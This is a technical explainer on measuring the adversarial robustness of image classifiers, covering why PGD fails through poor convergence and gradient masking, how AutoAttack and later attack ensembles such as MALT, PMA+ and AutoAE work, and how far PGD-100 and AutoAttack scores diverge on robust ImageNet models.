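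Liu, Hu and colleagues looked for this failure on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. For three of the models, they compared PGD with three other attacks and found between 173 and 215 images per comparison on which PGD failed and the other attack succeeded. On these images, PGD's loss was on average 0.10 to 0.20 higher than the successful attack's. The researchers put the rate of such cases at 1.5% to 3%. The averages don't prove that every failure had this cause, but they show that PGD often failed despite reaching a higher loss.

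Some attacks need more than 100 steps. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps with a step size of 1, presumably one colour level, but they also cite an attack that needed a million. They point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a defence that withstands only the shorter attack offers little protection.

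### How a confident model can hide its gradient

PGD fails much more badly when the gradient contains no usable information. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. Very large output scores alone can cause one form of it.

Let z_i be the model's score for class i before it converts the scores to probabilities. Researchers call these scores logits. The conversion and the loss are

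$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad L=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of L is p_i with respect to a wrong label's score and p_y − 1 with respect to the correct label's score. Since the probabilities of the wrong labels add up to 1 − p_y, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the image as

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

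Each term of the gradient is the direction that raises one wrong label's score relative to the correct label's, multiplied by the wrong label's probability. As the model becomes certain of the correct label, these probabilities approach zero, and so does the gradient.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would still move the image if arithmetic were exact, but computers round very small numbers to zero. Suppose there are two classes and the correct class's score leads by 200. The wrong label's probability is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, while the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer stores the probability as zero, which makes the gradient zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move the image.

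Dividing both scores by 100 reduces the lead to 2. The model still predicts the same label, because dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which score is larger, so the adversarial examples are the same as before. But the wrong label now has a probability of about 12%, which makes the gradient usable again.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 on 1,000 images, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Division alone made the same attack work and give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

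In their tests on the full test set, the model's clean accuracy was 81.30%, and PGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 78.94%. When they replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, PGD with steps of ε/4 reduced accuracy to 40.28%. The gradient of this loss is ∇z_i − ∇z_y, where i is the highest-scoring wrong label and y is the correct label. It doesn't include the probability factor that had shrunk to zero in the cross-entropy gradient. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 40.22%, so the cross-entropy run had overestimated robust accuracy by at least 38.7 points. Atzmon and colleagues had not made this mistake, as they had reported 43.17%.

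The cross-entropy score was also 78.94% at all three step sizes, with and without momentum. The identical scores were a symptom of the failure, because step size makes no difference when the steps don't change the image. Agreement to two decimal places between such different attacks can therefore be mistaken for a reliable result.

The gap was even larger for a network by Pang and colleagues that did not use adversarial training. PGD with steps of ε/4 left 85.73% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0.54% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. The Carlini–Wagner loss can also fail if the scaling of the scores is extreme enough. AutoAttack therefore includes the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which does not change when the scores are rescaled.

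Gradient masking has at least two causes besides large logits, and rescaling the logits fixes neither. Carlini and colleagues also describe defences with steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding the input. Adversarial training against a weak attack like FGSM can cause masking too, because the model may learn gradients that point in an unhelpful direction near each image.

### Why large batches can weaken the attack

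To save time, evaluators attack many images at once, and this can shrink the gradient further. Common software averages the loss over a batch by default. For a batch of N images,

$$L_{\text{batch}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i.$$

If the model processes each image independently, image i affects only L_i, so its gradient is N times smaller than it would be if the image were attacked alone. Exact arithmetic would preserve the signs, but rounding can turn the smallest entries into zero, as it can with high-confidence predictions.

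Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, measured how batch size affects attack strength on ImageNet-V2. They attacked four normally trained networks with FGSM and 32-step PGD, using batches of 1 to 128 images. Larger batches weakened the attacks on all four. The largest drop was for PGD with a Euclidean limit against InceptionV3, an older convolutional network, where the success rate fell from 94.54% with single images to 85.47% with batches of 128. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the effect without extra computation.

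They tested the numerical explanation by repeating the attacks with 16-bit numbers. The smallest positive 16-bit number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so dividing by 128 to average the loss over 128 images can round gradient entries of a few millionths to zero. The lower precision weakened the attacks at every batch size. But in large batches, 16-bit attacks with summed losses often did better than 32-bit attacks with averaged losses, which is hard to explain unless the averaging itself is the problem.

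The effect was much smaller for L-infinity attacks and for ResNet-50, which is reassuring for the evaluations discussed here. The Euclidean attack may suffer more because it divides the gradient by its length, and programs often add a small constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When the gradient is tiny, this constant makes the step too short. Redgrave and Crum did not test this explanation. They also tested no adversarially trained networks, so it is unknown how much the attack would weaken against a robust ResNet-50, but summing the losses is still the sensible default.

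### Checks for convergence and hidden gradients

An evaluator can begin by plotting the loss against the step number for a few images. The loss should rise for most of the run and then flatten. If it keeps jumping, the step is probably too large. If it is still rising at step 100, the attack needs more steps or larger ones. A loss that never moves suggests a missing gradient, which the evaluator can confirm by counting the gradient's zero entries and then dividing the logits by 10 or 100.

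Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack breaks more images. This catches a run that stopped too early, but it can't detect the failure on the Atzmon model, because an attack with a zero gradient achieves no more in 200 steps than in 100.

Larger budgets are a better test for that kind of failure. Robust accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and it should eventually fall to the level of guessing or below. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can get more than 0.1% of the ImageNet validation set right, because the set has 1,000 equally common classes. Accuracy should approach zero well before that. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 with adversarial training, Liu, Hu and colleagues found that PGD succeeded on 31.53% of images at 4/255, 56.55% at 8/255, 92.12% at 16/255 and 99.43% at 24/255.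 The robust accuracy of MadryLab's ImageNet ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 also falls, to 1.37% at 16/255.

These checks can miss errors of a few points. Addepalli and colleagues increased the budget against their defence until a seven-step PGD left no image correctly classified. They also found that the loss under a single-step attack rose linearly with the budget, as it should when the gradient accurately predicts how the loss changes near an image. The defence still scored 5.3 points higher under PGD-1000 than under AutoAttack.

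Comparing PGD with an attack that uses no gradients can reveal whether PGD is failing. On the Atzmon model, Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's output scores, left 47.99% of images correctly classified, against 78.94% for PGD with cross-entropy. A white-box attacker can do everything that a random search can, so the gradient attack is failing if the random search breaks more images. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, since attacks with similar average success rates can fail on different images. In one test by Liu, Hu and colleagues, PGD broke 56.55% of the images and the Carlini–Wagner attack 56.28%, but only 54.71% were broken by both. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded would have lowered the measured robust accuracy from 43.45% under PGD alone to 41.88%.

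## How does AutoAttack work?

AutoAttack runs four attacks on the same images, with the same settings for every model, and counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds. Croce and Hein designed it after finding that many robustness scores were inflated because PGD used a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and others because models were tested with only one kind of attack. Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a new loss. The remaining two, FAB and Square Attack, use quite different search methods.

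| Attack | What it looks for | Length | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | The highest cross-entropy loss | 1 run of 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | A particular wrong label in each run | 9 runs of 100 steps | 900 | 900 |
| FAB-T | The smallest change that produces a particular wrong label | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | A smaller lead for the correct label, through random changes | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |

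The evaluator supplies the model, the images, the norm and the budget, and has nothing to tune. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and drops an image once one of them breaks it. An image that survives all four takes 9,727 passes, where a forward pass computes the model's scores and a backward pass computes a gradient. The pass counts come from *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024).

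### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with steps large enough to cross the whole permitted range and shortens them when progress stalls. Like PGD, it moves every colour value by a step η in the direction of the gradient's sign and projects the result onto the budget. It goes only three quarters of the way to that point, however, and adds a quarter of the previous move:

$$z^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\eta^{k}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^{k}))\big),$$

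$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^{k})+0.25\,(x^{k}-x^{k-1})\big).$$

Suppose a green value was 120 in the original image, the budget is eight levels, and the last update raised the value from 121 to 124. With a step of four levels and a positive gradient, plain PGD would move it to 128. APGD moves it to 127.75, adding 3 levels for the gradient step and 0.75 for momentum. If the gradient is negative, plain PGD would move the value back to 120, while APGD moves it only to 121.75. The momentum term damps sudden reversals, which matters most early in the run, when the steps are largest.

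The first step is 2ε. After that, APGD decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve the step or leave it alone. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the run. Each interval is then shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, until the intervals reach a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

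1. Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

Under the first condition, the step size stays at 2ε only if at least 17 of the first 22 updates raise the loss. The second condition detects a search that keeps moving without making progress. Suppose that between steps 41 and 57, a cycle of three small increases in the loss and one large decrease that cancels them occurs four times. Exactly 75% of the updates raise the loss, so the first condition doesn't reduce the step size, even though the search has made no progress.

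After each halving, APGD resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. In the earlier one-input example with the loss δ − δ², a fixed step of 0.25 left PGD alternating between 0.35 and 0.6. Leaving momentum aside, APGD would halve the step because only half of the updates raised the loss. It would return to 0.6, where the loss is higher than at 0.35, and take a step of 0.125 to 0.475. Two more halvings would bring it to 0.506, close to the maximum at 0.5. If APGD halves the step at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step shrinks from 2ε to ε/64, which is a sixteenth of a colour level at a budget of 4/255.

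Because the checkpoints are set as fractions of the run's length, a 100-step run differs from the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run. The longer run uses the largest step size for at least 220 updates. Croce and Hein found that the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher.

They also compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models defended against L-infinity attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lost mainly on models where a fixed step of 2ε worked best, which is a sign of gradient masking. APGD shortens its step when progress is poor, and this hurts it on such models.

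### The DLR loss

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the weakness of cross-entropy that a very confident model exposes. Let z_y be the score of the correct label, and let z_(1), z_(2) and so on be the model's scores in descending order. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the wrong labels. Dividing by another difference between scores cancels their scale. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when it is wrong.

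Take a model with four labels and scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the first label is correct. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten gives −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is −0.5 again. The other two losses do change:

| Loss | Scores 5, 3, 1, 0 | Scores 50, 30, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | 0.000000002 |
| Carlini–Wagner | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

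The DLR loss has the same value for both versions of the model at every image, so its gradient is also the same. The denominator uses the third-highest score because, with the second-highest, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the model is right. The loss would then be a constant −1 with zero gradient, which would make it useless for the attack.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form that tries to raise the score of one chosen wrong label t above that of the correct label:

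$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}.$$

In the example, aiming at the second label gives −2/4.5 ≈ −0.44 and aiming at the third gives −4/4.5 ≈ −0.89. The denominator uses an average because, as before, the third-highest score alone would make the loss constant, in this case whenever t is the third-ranked label. A targeted run also succeeds if the model chooses a wrong label other than t.

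Croce and Hein's comparison on the 43 models separates the effect of the loss from that of the step rule. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts, and the DLR loss was in its untargeted form. These are the average robust accuracies:

| Loss | PGD with momentum and step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

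The PGD column reports the fixed-step version that most often did best. Replacing it with APGD, still using cross-entropy, lowered average accuracy by 0.84 points. Switching the loss to DLR lowered it by another 5.47 points, so the loss mattered much more than the step rule. A few models with badly masked gradients account for much of this second drop. On the network by Pang and colleagues without adversarial training, accuracy under APGD was about 89% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. This model alone contributes about 2 of the 5.47 points.

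The Carlini–Wagner and DLR losses give similar robust accuracy on average, but DLR is the safer choice. On individual models, robust accuracy measured with Carlini–Wagner was up to 21 points higher than with DLR and never more than 5 points lower.

### FAB-T and Square Attack

APGD looks for any adversarial example within the budget. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which instead looks for the smallest change that produces an error. AutoAttack then checks whether that change is within the budget.

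FAB treats the model as linear around the current image and estimates where the decision boundary lies. For a target label t, the L-infinity distance from an image to the boundary of a linear model is

$$r_t=\frac{z_y-z_t}{\|\nabla z_y-\nabla z_t\|_1},$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of all the gradient differences. In the three-input example of the previous section, the correct label led by 0.3 and the weights were 2, −1 and 0.5. The distance is therefore 0.3/3.5 ≈ 0.086, which is why a budget of 0.1 was enough to change the label. A deep network is not linear, so FAB moves towards the estimated boundary, computes new gradients and estimates again. Once it has crossed the boundary, it moves part of the way back towards the original image and looks for a closer crossing.

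Rescaling the scores doesn't affect the estimate, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number. FAB also uses the gradients of the scores themselves, so it avoids the vanishing probabilities that can stop a cross-entropy attack. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every label's score at each step, which would mean 1,000 gradients on ImageNet. The targeted version, FAB-T, considers only the boundary between the correct label and one target at a time.

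Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (*Square Attack*, 2019) designed it for attackers who can see only a model's output scores. It tries to reduce the correct label's lead over the strongest wrong label, which is the same as raising the Carlini–Wagner loss (formula in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, 2024).

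At each step, the attack picks a square at a random position and shifts its colour values up or down by the full budget. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead shrinks. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes how the squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, or about 200 pixels per side in a 224 by 224 image. AutoAttack uses a schedule meant for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, so it never tries the smallest squares.

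### The worst-case rule

Written as a formula, AutoAttack's score on n images is

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\prod_{a=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}\{\text{attack } a \text{ fails on image } i\},$$

where c_i is 1 if the model classifies the unmodified image i correctly and 0 otherwise. A single success makes the product zero.

The combined score can be clearly lower than the score for any single attack when the four attacks succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang, robust accuracy was 33.61% under targeted APGD-DLR and 31.19% under FAB-T, but 29.35% under all four attacks together. At least 1.84% of the images were therefore classified correctly under FAB-T, the strongest single attack on this model, but misclassified under another attack.

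### Nine targets among 1,000 labels

The targeted attacks aim for the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the unmodified image. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, these are all the wrong labels. On ImageNet, they are only 9 of 999. No part of AutoAttack targets the other 990, though APGD-CE and Square Attack can still produce any of them.

The nine highest-scoring labels are not always the easiest to reach. Suppose label A scores 2 points below the correct label, and the best change to the image closes that gap by 10 points per unit of distance. Label B scores 3 points below the correct label, but its gap closes by 30 points per unit. If the model were linear, A would be 0.2 units away and B 0.1, so an attack that ranks labels by score would try the harder label first.

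Melamed and colleagues based their attack, MALT, on this calculation. It takes the 100 wrong labels with the highest scores and divides each label's gap by the size of the corresponding gradient difference. It then runs targeted APGD-DLR on the nine labels that appear closest. They show two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but APGD succeeded when targeted at the label MALT chose. That label ranked 18th by score for one image and 52nd for the other.

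In all of the MALT paper's tests on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and some that AutoAttack missed. It did this without FAB or Square Attack and with about a fifth as many passes. Part of AutoAttack's remaining error on ImageNet therefore comes from its choice of target labels, and running it longer against the same nine labels would not remove that part.

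### The original tests

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs (they used a modified version for randomised defences). AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of the 49 models. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack gave 52.84% and the original evaluation gave 52.81%. The original evaluation used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

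Some published figures came from only part of a test set, so small differences may include sampling error. That error cannot plausibly explain differences of 30 points. In those cases, the original attacks missed a large share of the adversarial examples.

The results for the separate attacks show why Croce and Hein did not rely on one of them:

| Attack | Models with a lower score than published | Largest gap to the best single attack |
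|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 45 of 49 | less than 12 points |
| FAB-T | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Targeted APGD-DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. Its worst case was the CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues, which makes the model's output jump abruptly as the image changes, so gradients are unreliable. Targeted APGD-DLR left 32.34% accuracy on that model, while FAB-T did not break any images. Square Attack, usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, left 20.44%. It also reduced accuracy below the published figures for all nine MNIST models.

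For most adversarially trained models, three of AutoAttack's four attacks add very little to the fourth. AutoAttack includes them partly because the evaluator can't know in advance which models are the exceptions. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### The Engstrom ResNet-50, attack by attack

Croce and Hein tested only one ImageNet model in the L-infinity setting, the Engstrom ResNet-50, with a budget of 4/255. Without an attack, the model correctly classified 634 of the 1,000 validation images they used.

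| Attack | Robust accuracy | Images broken, out of 634 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 31.0% | 324 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 27.7% | 357 |
| FAB-T | 28.4% | 350 |
| Square Attack | 46.8% | 166 |
| All four | 27.6% | 358 |

The other three attacks together broke only one image that targeted APGD-DLR had missed. On the Engstrom model trained with a Euclidean limit of 3.0, they did not lower the score.

The advantage of targeted APGD-DLR on the L-infinity model seems to come from the targets rather than the DLR loss. Untargeted APGD-DLR with five restarts left robust accuracy at 32.0%, making it a slightly weaker attack than APGD-CE. Targeting nine labels in turn lowered robust accuracy to 27.7%. The targeted runs took 900 steps in total and the untargeted runs 500, but extra steps alone rarely make a difference of more than four points. An untargeted attack works on whichever wrong label currently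 scores highest, and may get stuck on one that it can't raise above the correct label within the budget.

MadryLab's published score for this model was 33.38%, which is 5.78 points above AutoAttack's. Only part of that difference is certainly attack error, because the published score was not measured on the same 1,000 images. On those images, PGD's best score in the previous section was 31.4%, so PGD failed on at least 38 images for which AutoAttack found adversarial examples.

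### The probability margin loss and PMA+

Later attacks have improved on AutoAttack mostly by changing the loss or the combination of attacks. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, proposed the probability margin loss. It is the highest probability of a wrong label minus the probability of the correct label:

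$$L_{\text{PM}}=p_{\max}-p_y.$$

The loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. The previous section compared two altered versions of a CIFAR-10 picture. The one that failed to fool the model has a probability margin of 20.24% − 30.25%, or about −0.10, and the one that succeeded has a margin of 57.45% − 34.74%, or about 0.23. The probability margin therefore ranks them correctly, unlike cross-entropy.

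The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{PM}}=p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y)+p_{\max}\,\nabla\log p_{\max}.$$

The first term pushes the correct label down and the second pushes the strongest wrong label up, each in proportion to the label's current probability. The loss can still fail on a very confident model because it becomes nearly flat. For example, the loss is −0.75 for the scores 5, 3, 1 and 0, but almost exactly −1 when those scores are multiplied by ten.

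Xie and colleagues built the probability margin attack (PMA) around this loss. In their main setting, it runs for 100 steps. The first 25 use only one of the two probabilities, and the rest use the difference between them. In both stages, the step size falls smoothly from 2ε to almost zero.

PMA was tested on 11 robust ImageNet models at a perturbation budget of 4/255, none of them a ResNet-50. On a Swin-B, a Transformer, ordinary 100-step PGD reduced accuracy to 57.26% with the cross-entropy loss, 56.69% with DLR, 56.28% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 54.93% with the probability margin loss. PMA reduced it to 54.41% and AutoAttack to 54.30%. On all 11 models, accuracy under PMA was within 0.34 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

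In the same PGD tests, untargeted DLR did worse than cross-entropy on eight of the 11 models, consistent with the result for the Engstrom ResNet-50. The large average benefit of DLR in the 2020 comparison, which covered mostly CIFAR-10 and MNIST models, does not extend to robust ImageNet models in general.

PMA+ combines PMA with targeted APGD on nine labels and counts an image as broken if either attack succeeds. It gave a lower score than AutoAttack on all 11 ImageNet models, but only by 0.03 to 0.09 points. In a test on 10,000 images, that would be a net difference of three to nine images.

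These small differences suggest that AutoAttack has little attack error on ordinary adversarially trained models, but they do not put an upper limit on that error. The two ensembles are bound to agree on many images because targeted APGD is also one of AutoAttack's components. Both also target only nine labels, so they could easily miss an adversarial example that leads to, for example, the 52nd-ranked label.

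A broader test on CIFAR-10, where nine targets cover every wrong label, is somewhat reassuring. Xie and colleagues combined PMA with 16 other attacks and got scores 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's on nine of ten models. The difference was 0.99 points on the tenth, a defence that mixes the outputs of different networks.

The SDM attack of Liu, Hu and colleagues also tries to maximise the probability margin, but in several stages with different losses. A robust ImageNet Swin-L had 29.69% accuracy under SDM at 8/255 and 29.48% under AutoAttack. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.25 to 0.54 points on eight ResNet-34s for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

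### AutoAE and the ResNet-50 checkpoints

The differences are larger on the ResNet-50s. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) use an algorithm called AutoAE to choose the attacks. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. It would choose an attack that breaks 40 more images in 100 steps before one that breaks 50 more in 250 steps, because the first breaks 0.4 more images per step and the second only 0.2.

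They ran the algorithm on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with a limit of 1,000 steps in total. The resulting L-infinity ensemble had four members, including attacks with three different losses. They then used it without any changes on other models, among them the three robust ResNet-50s on RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images:

| ResNet-50 checkpoint | AutoAttack | AutoAE | Difference |
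|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | 34.96% | 34.36% | 0.60 points |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 29.22% | 28.86% | 0.36 points |
| Wong and colleagues | 26.24% | 24.80% | 1.44 points |

If these scores are right, AutoAttack missed at least 30 vulnerable images on the Salman model, 18 on the Engstrom model and 72 on the Wong model. The smallest difference in the table is four times the largest difference that PMA+ produced on ImageNet. Both sets of results can be right, because PMA+ was tested on different models, none of them a ResNet-50.

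There is reason to be cautious about Liu, Peng and Tang's results, however. They also built an ensemble specifically for Rebuffi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the leading one at the time, and reported that it lowered robust accuracy from about 66.5% to 46.3%. Xie and colleagues ran 17 attacks on what appears to be the same model, and its robust accuracy was still 66.52%. A gap of 20 points between two strong ensembles is hard to explain unless something went wrong, such as an attack exceeding its budget. RobustBench's table of best-known scores also still gives the AutoAttack figures for all three ResNet-50s.

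The ResNet-50 results come from a different ensemble and are much less surprising, so they may well be correct. Anyone who wants to rely on them should rerun the attack and measure the largest change in each image where it succeeds. Until then, it is reasonable to assume that AutoAttack's score for the Salman and Engstrom models is too high by a few tenths of a point, and possibly by more.

### Measuring the distance to the worst case

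AutoAttack doesn't indicate how many adversarial examples it has missed. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) see this as a basic limitation and instead use a large pool of attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest successful change. For each image, they record the smallest change that any attack in the pool finds. These values give a robustness curve, called the attack frontier, and they can judge each attack against it.

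Their index compares areas under the curves. Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the pool's smallest successful changes are 2 and 5 colour levels. One attack in the pool finds changes of 3 and 5 levels. The area under the frontier is the average of 2 and 5, or 3.5, and the area under the attack's own curve is 4. The frontier reaches zero at 5 levels, so an attack that never succeeded would leave an area of 5. The attack in the example removes 5 − 4 = 1 unit, while the whole pool removes 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so its index is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An index of 1 means that the attack matches the pool's best result at every budget.

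Scionis and colleagues then build ensembles with a greedy rule similar to AutoAE's. At each stage they choose the attack and number of queries that raise the average index most per additional query. They tested ensembles with query limits of up to 12,000 on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models that they had not used to build the ensembles. The ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 of the 13 models under an L-infinity perturbation limit, but on 12 under a Euclidean one, even with only 4,000 queries.

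AutoAttack therefore remains competitive for L-infinity robustness after six years. The index also depends on the pool of attacks, because it measures the distance to the best attack in the pool and not to the true worst case. If every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial example, the frontier is too high for that image, and the error does not show up in the index.

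## How far apart are PGD-100 and AutoAttack on robust ImageNet models?

PGD-100 usually gives a robust accuracy 2 to 5 points higher than AutoAttack on ImageNet models with ordinary adversarial training. This gap matters when reading older results because, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recounts, "robust accuracy" became popular as a name for accuracy under PGD with a fixed step size.

The most useful comparison for ResNet-50 comes from ARES-Bench. Liu and colleagues ran both attacks at 4/255 on the same 1,000 randomly drawn validation images. Their PGD-100 started from random noise and took steps of 1/255, a quarter of the budget. They ran AutoAttack in its standard version. These are the results for the three ResNet-50s and some of the other models:

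| Model | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the PGD-100 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | 34.3% | 30.9% | 3.4 | 10% |
| ResNet-50, ARES model | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 42.1% | 36.9% | 5.2 | 12% |
| ResNet-101, ARES model | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 | 9% |
| ResNet-152, ARES model | 49.6% | 46.7% | 2.9 | 6% |
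| ResNet-152, feature denoising | 48.8% | 41.0% | 7.8 | 16% |
| ViT-B, ARES model | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 | 5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ARES model | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 | 3% |
| Swin-L, ARES model | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 | 3% |

The last column shows the fraction of each PGD-100 score that is lost under AutoAttack. PGD-100 failed to fool the Salman model on 421 images, and AutoAttack found adversarial examples for at least 52 of them, or one in eight. For the Swin-L, the figure is about one in 40.

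The single-step attack FGSM left the Salman model with 46.7% accuracy. Going from one step to 100 with PGD-100 lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, and switching from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowered it by another 5.2. On the Engstrom model, the extra steps had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by 8.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the switch to AutoAttack.

The gap averages 4.4 points for the three ResNet-50s and 2.3 points for the six ConvNeXt and Swin models that Liu and colleagues trained. One possible reason is that a less robust model has more images whose nearest adversarial example is only just within the budget, where a weak search is likely to miss it, but nobody seems to have tested this. Subtracting a fixed number of points from a PGD-100 score is a poor way to estimate the AutoAttack score, because a correction taken from Transformers would be too small for a ResNet-50, and the gap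 varies by almost two points even among the three ResNet-50s.

### What a rank correlation of 0.994 can hide

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and colleagues ran both attacks on 17 RobustBench models, using the ARES-Bench images and the same budget. The gaps between the two attacks' scores ranged from 1.1 to 6.0 points and averaged 3.0. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.994, where 1 would mean that both attacks put the models in the same order.

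Reznik and colleagues mainly asked whether robust models classify images as people do. They compared robustness with human agreement using only the PGD-100 scores, because AutoAttack ranked the models almost identically. That was sensible for a question about the whole group of models, but it doesn't mean PGD-100 is enough to tell which of two similar models is more robust.

The formula for the rank correlation shows why. Let dᵢ be the difference between model i's rank under PGD-100 and its rank under AutoAttack, and let n be the number of models. Then

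$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Two models that swap neighbouring ranks add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum of squared rank differences. The table of 17 models contains two such swaps and a tie under AutoAttack that adds 0.5, so the sum is 4.5. Spearman's rank correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 4.5)/(17 × (17² − 1)) = 1 − 27/4,896 ≈ 0.994.

Swaps between neighbouring models barely lower the rank correlation, because its formula has a large denominator. Suppose changing the attack swapped the first and second models, the third and fourth, and so on down the list. Sixteen of the 17 models would change rank, but the correlation would still be 0.98.

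Most pairs of models are also too far apart for their order to reverse. The PGD-100 scores run from 42.3% to 64.4%, and only 22 of the 136 pairs are within 2.5 points of each other. Both reversals are among those 22. If the comparison covered only the three models that scored between 57% and 60% under PGD-100, a single reversal would lower the correlation to 0.5.

The choice of models probably strengthened the correlation too. Reznik and colleagues began with the 24 highest-ranked models on RobustBench, which ranks models by AutoAttack score and leaves out many kinds of defence on which standard attacks tend to fail. They then removed seven models related to those used to generate their test images, including a mixed classifier on which PGD-100 does unusually badly. The correlation therefore applies to established, mostly adversarially trained models, and is weak evidence of how well PGD-100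 would rank a new kind of defence.

Four models appear in both studies, so their scores can be compared. For the XCiT-S and XCiT-M, two Transformers, the scores agree to within 0.1 points. For the larger XCiT-L, Liu and colleagues list 57.1% under PGD-100 and Reznik and colleagues list 52.1%, although the clean and AutoAttack scores match exactly. The 57.1% is probably a misprint, since it is also higher than the model's 55.7% under FGSM, which is normally the weaker attack. The XCiT-L loses to a ConvNeXt-S and a ViT-B under AutoAttack, and with 52.1% it also loses to both under PGD-100. The 57.1% would put it ahead of both under PGD-100, creating two false reversals.

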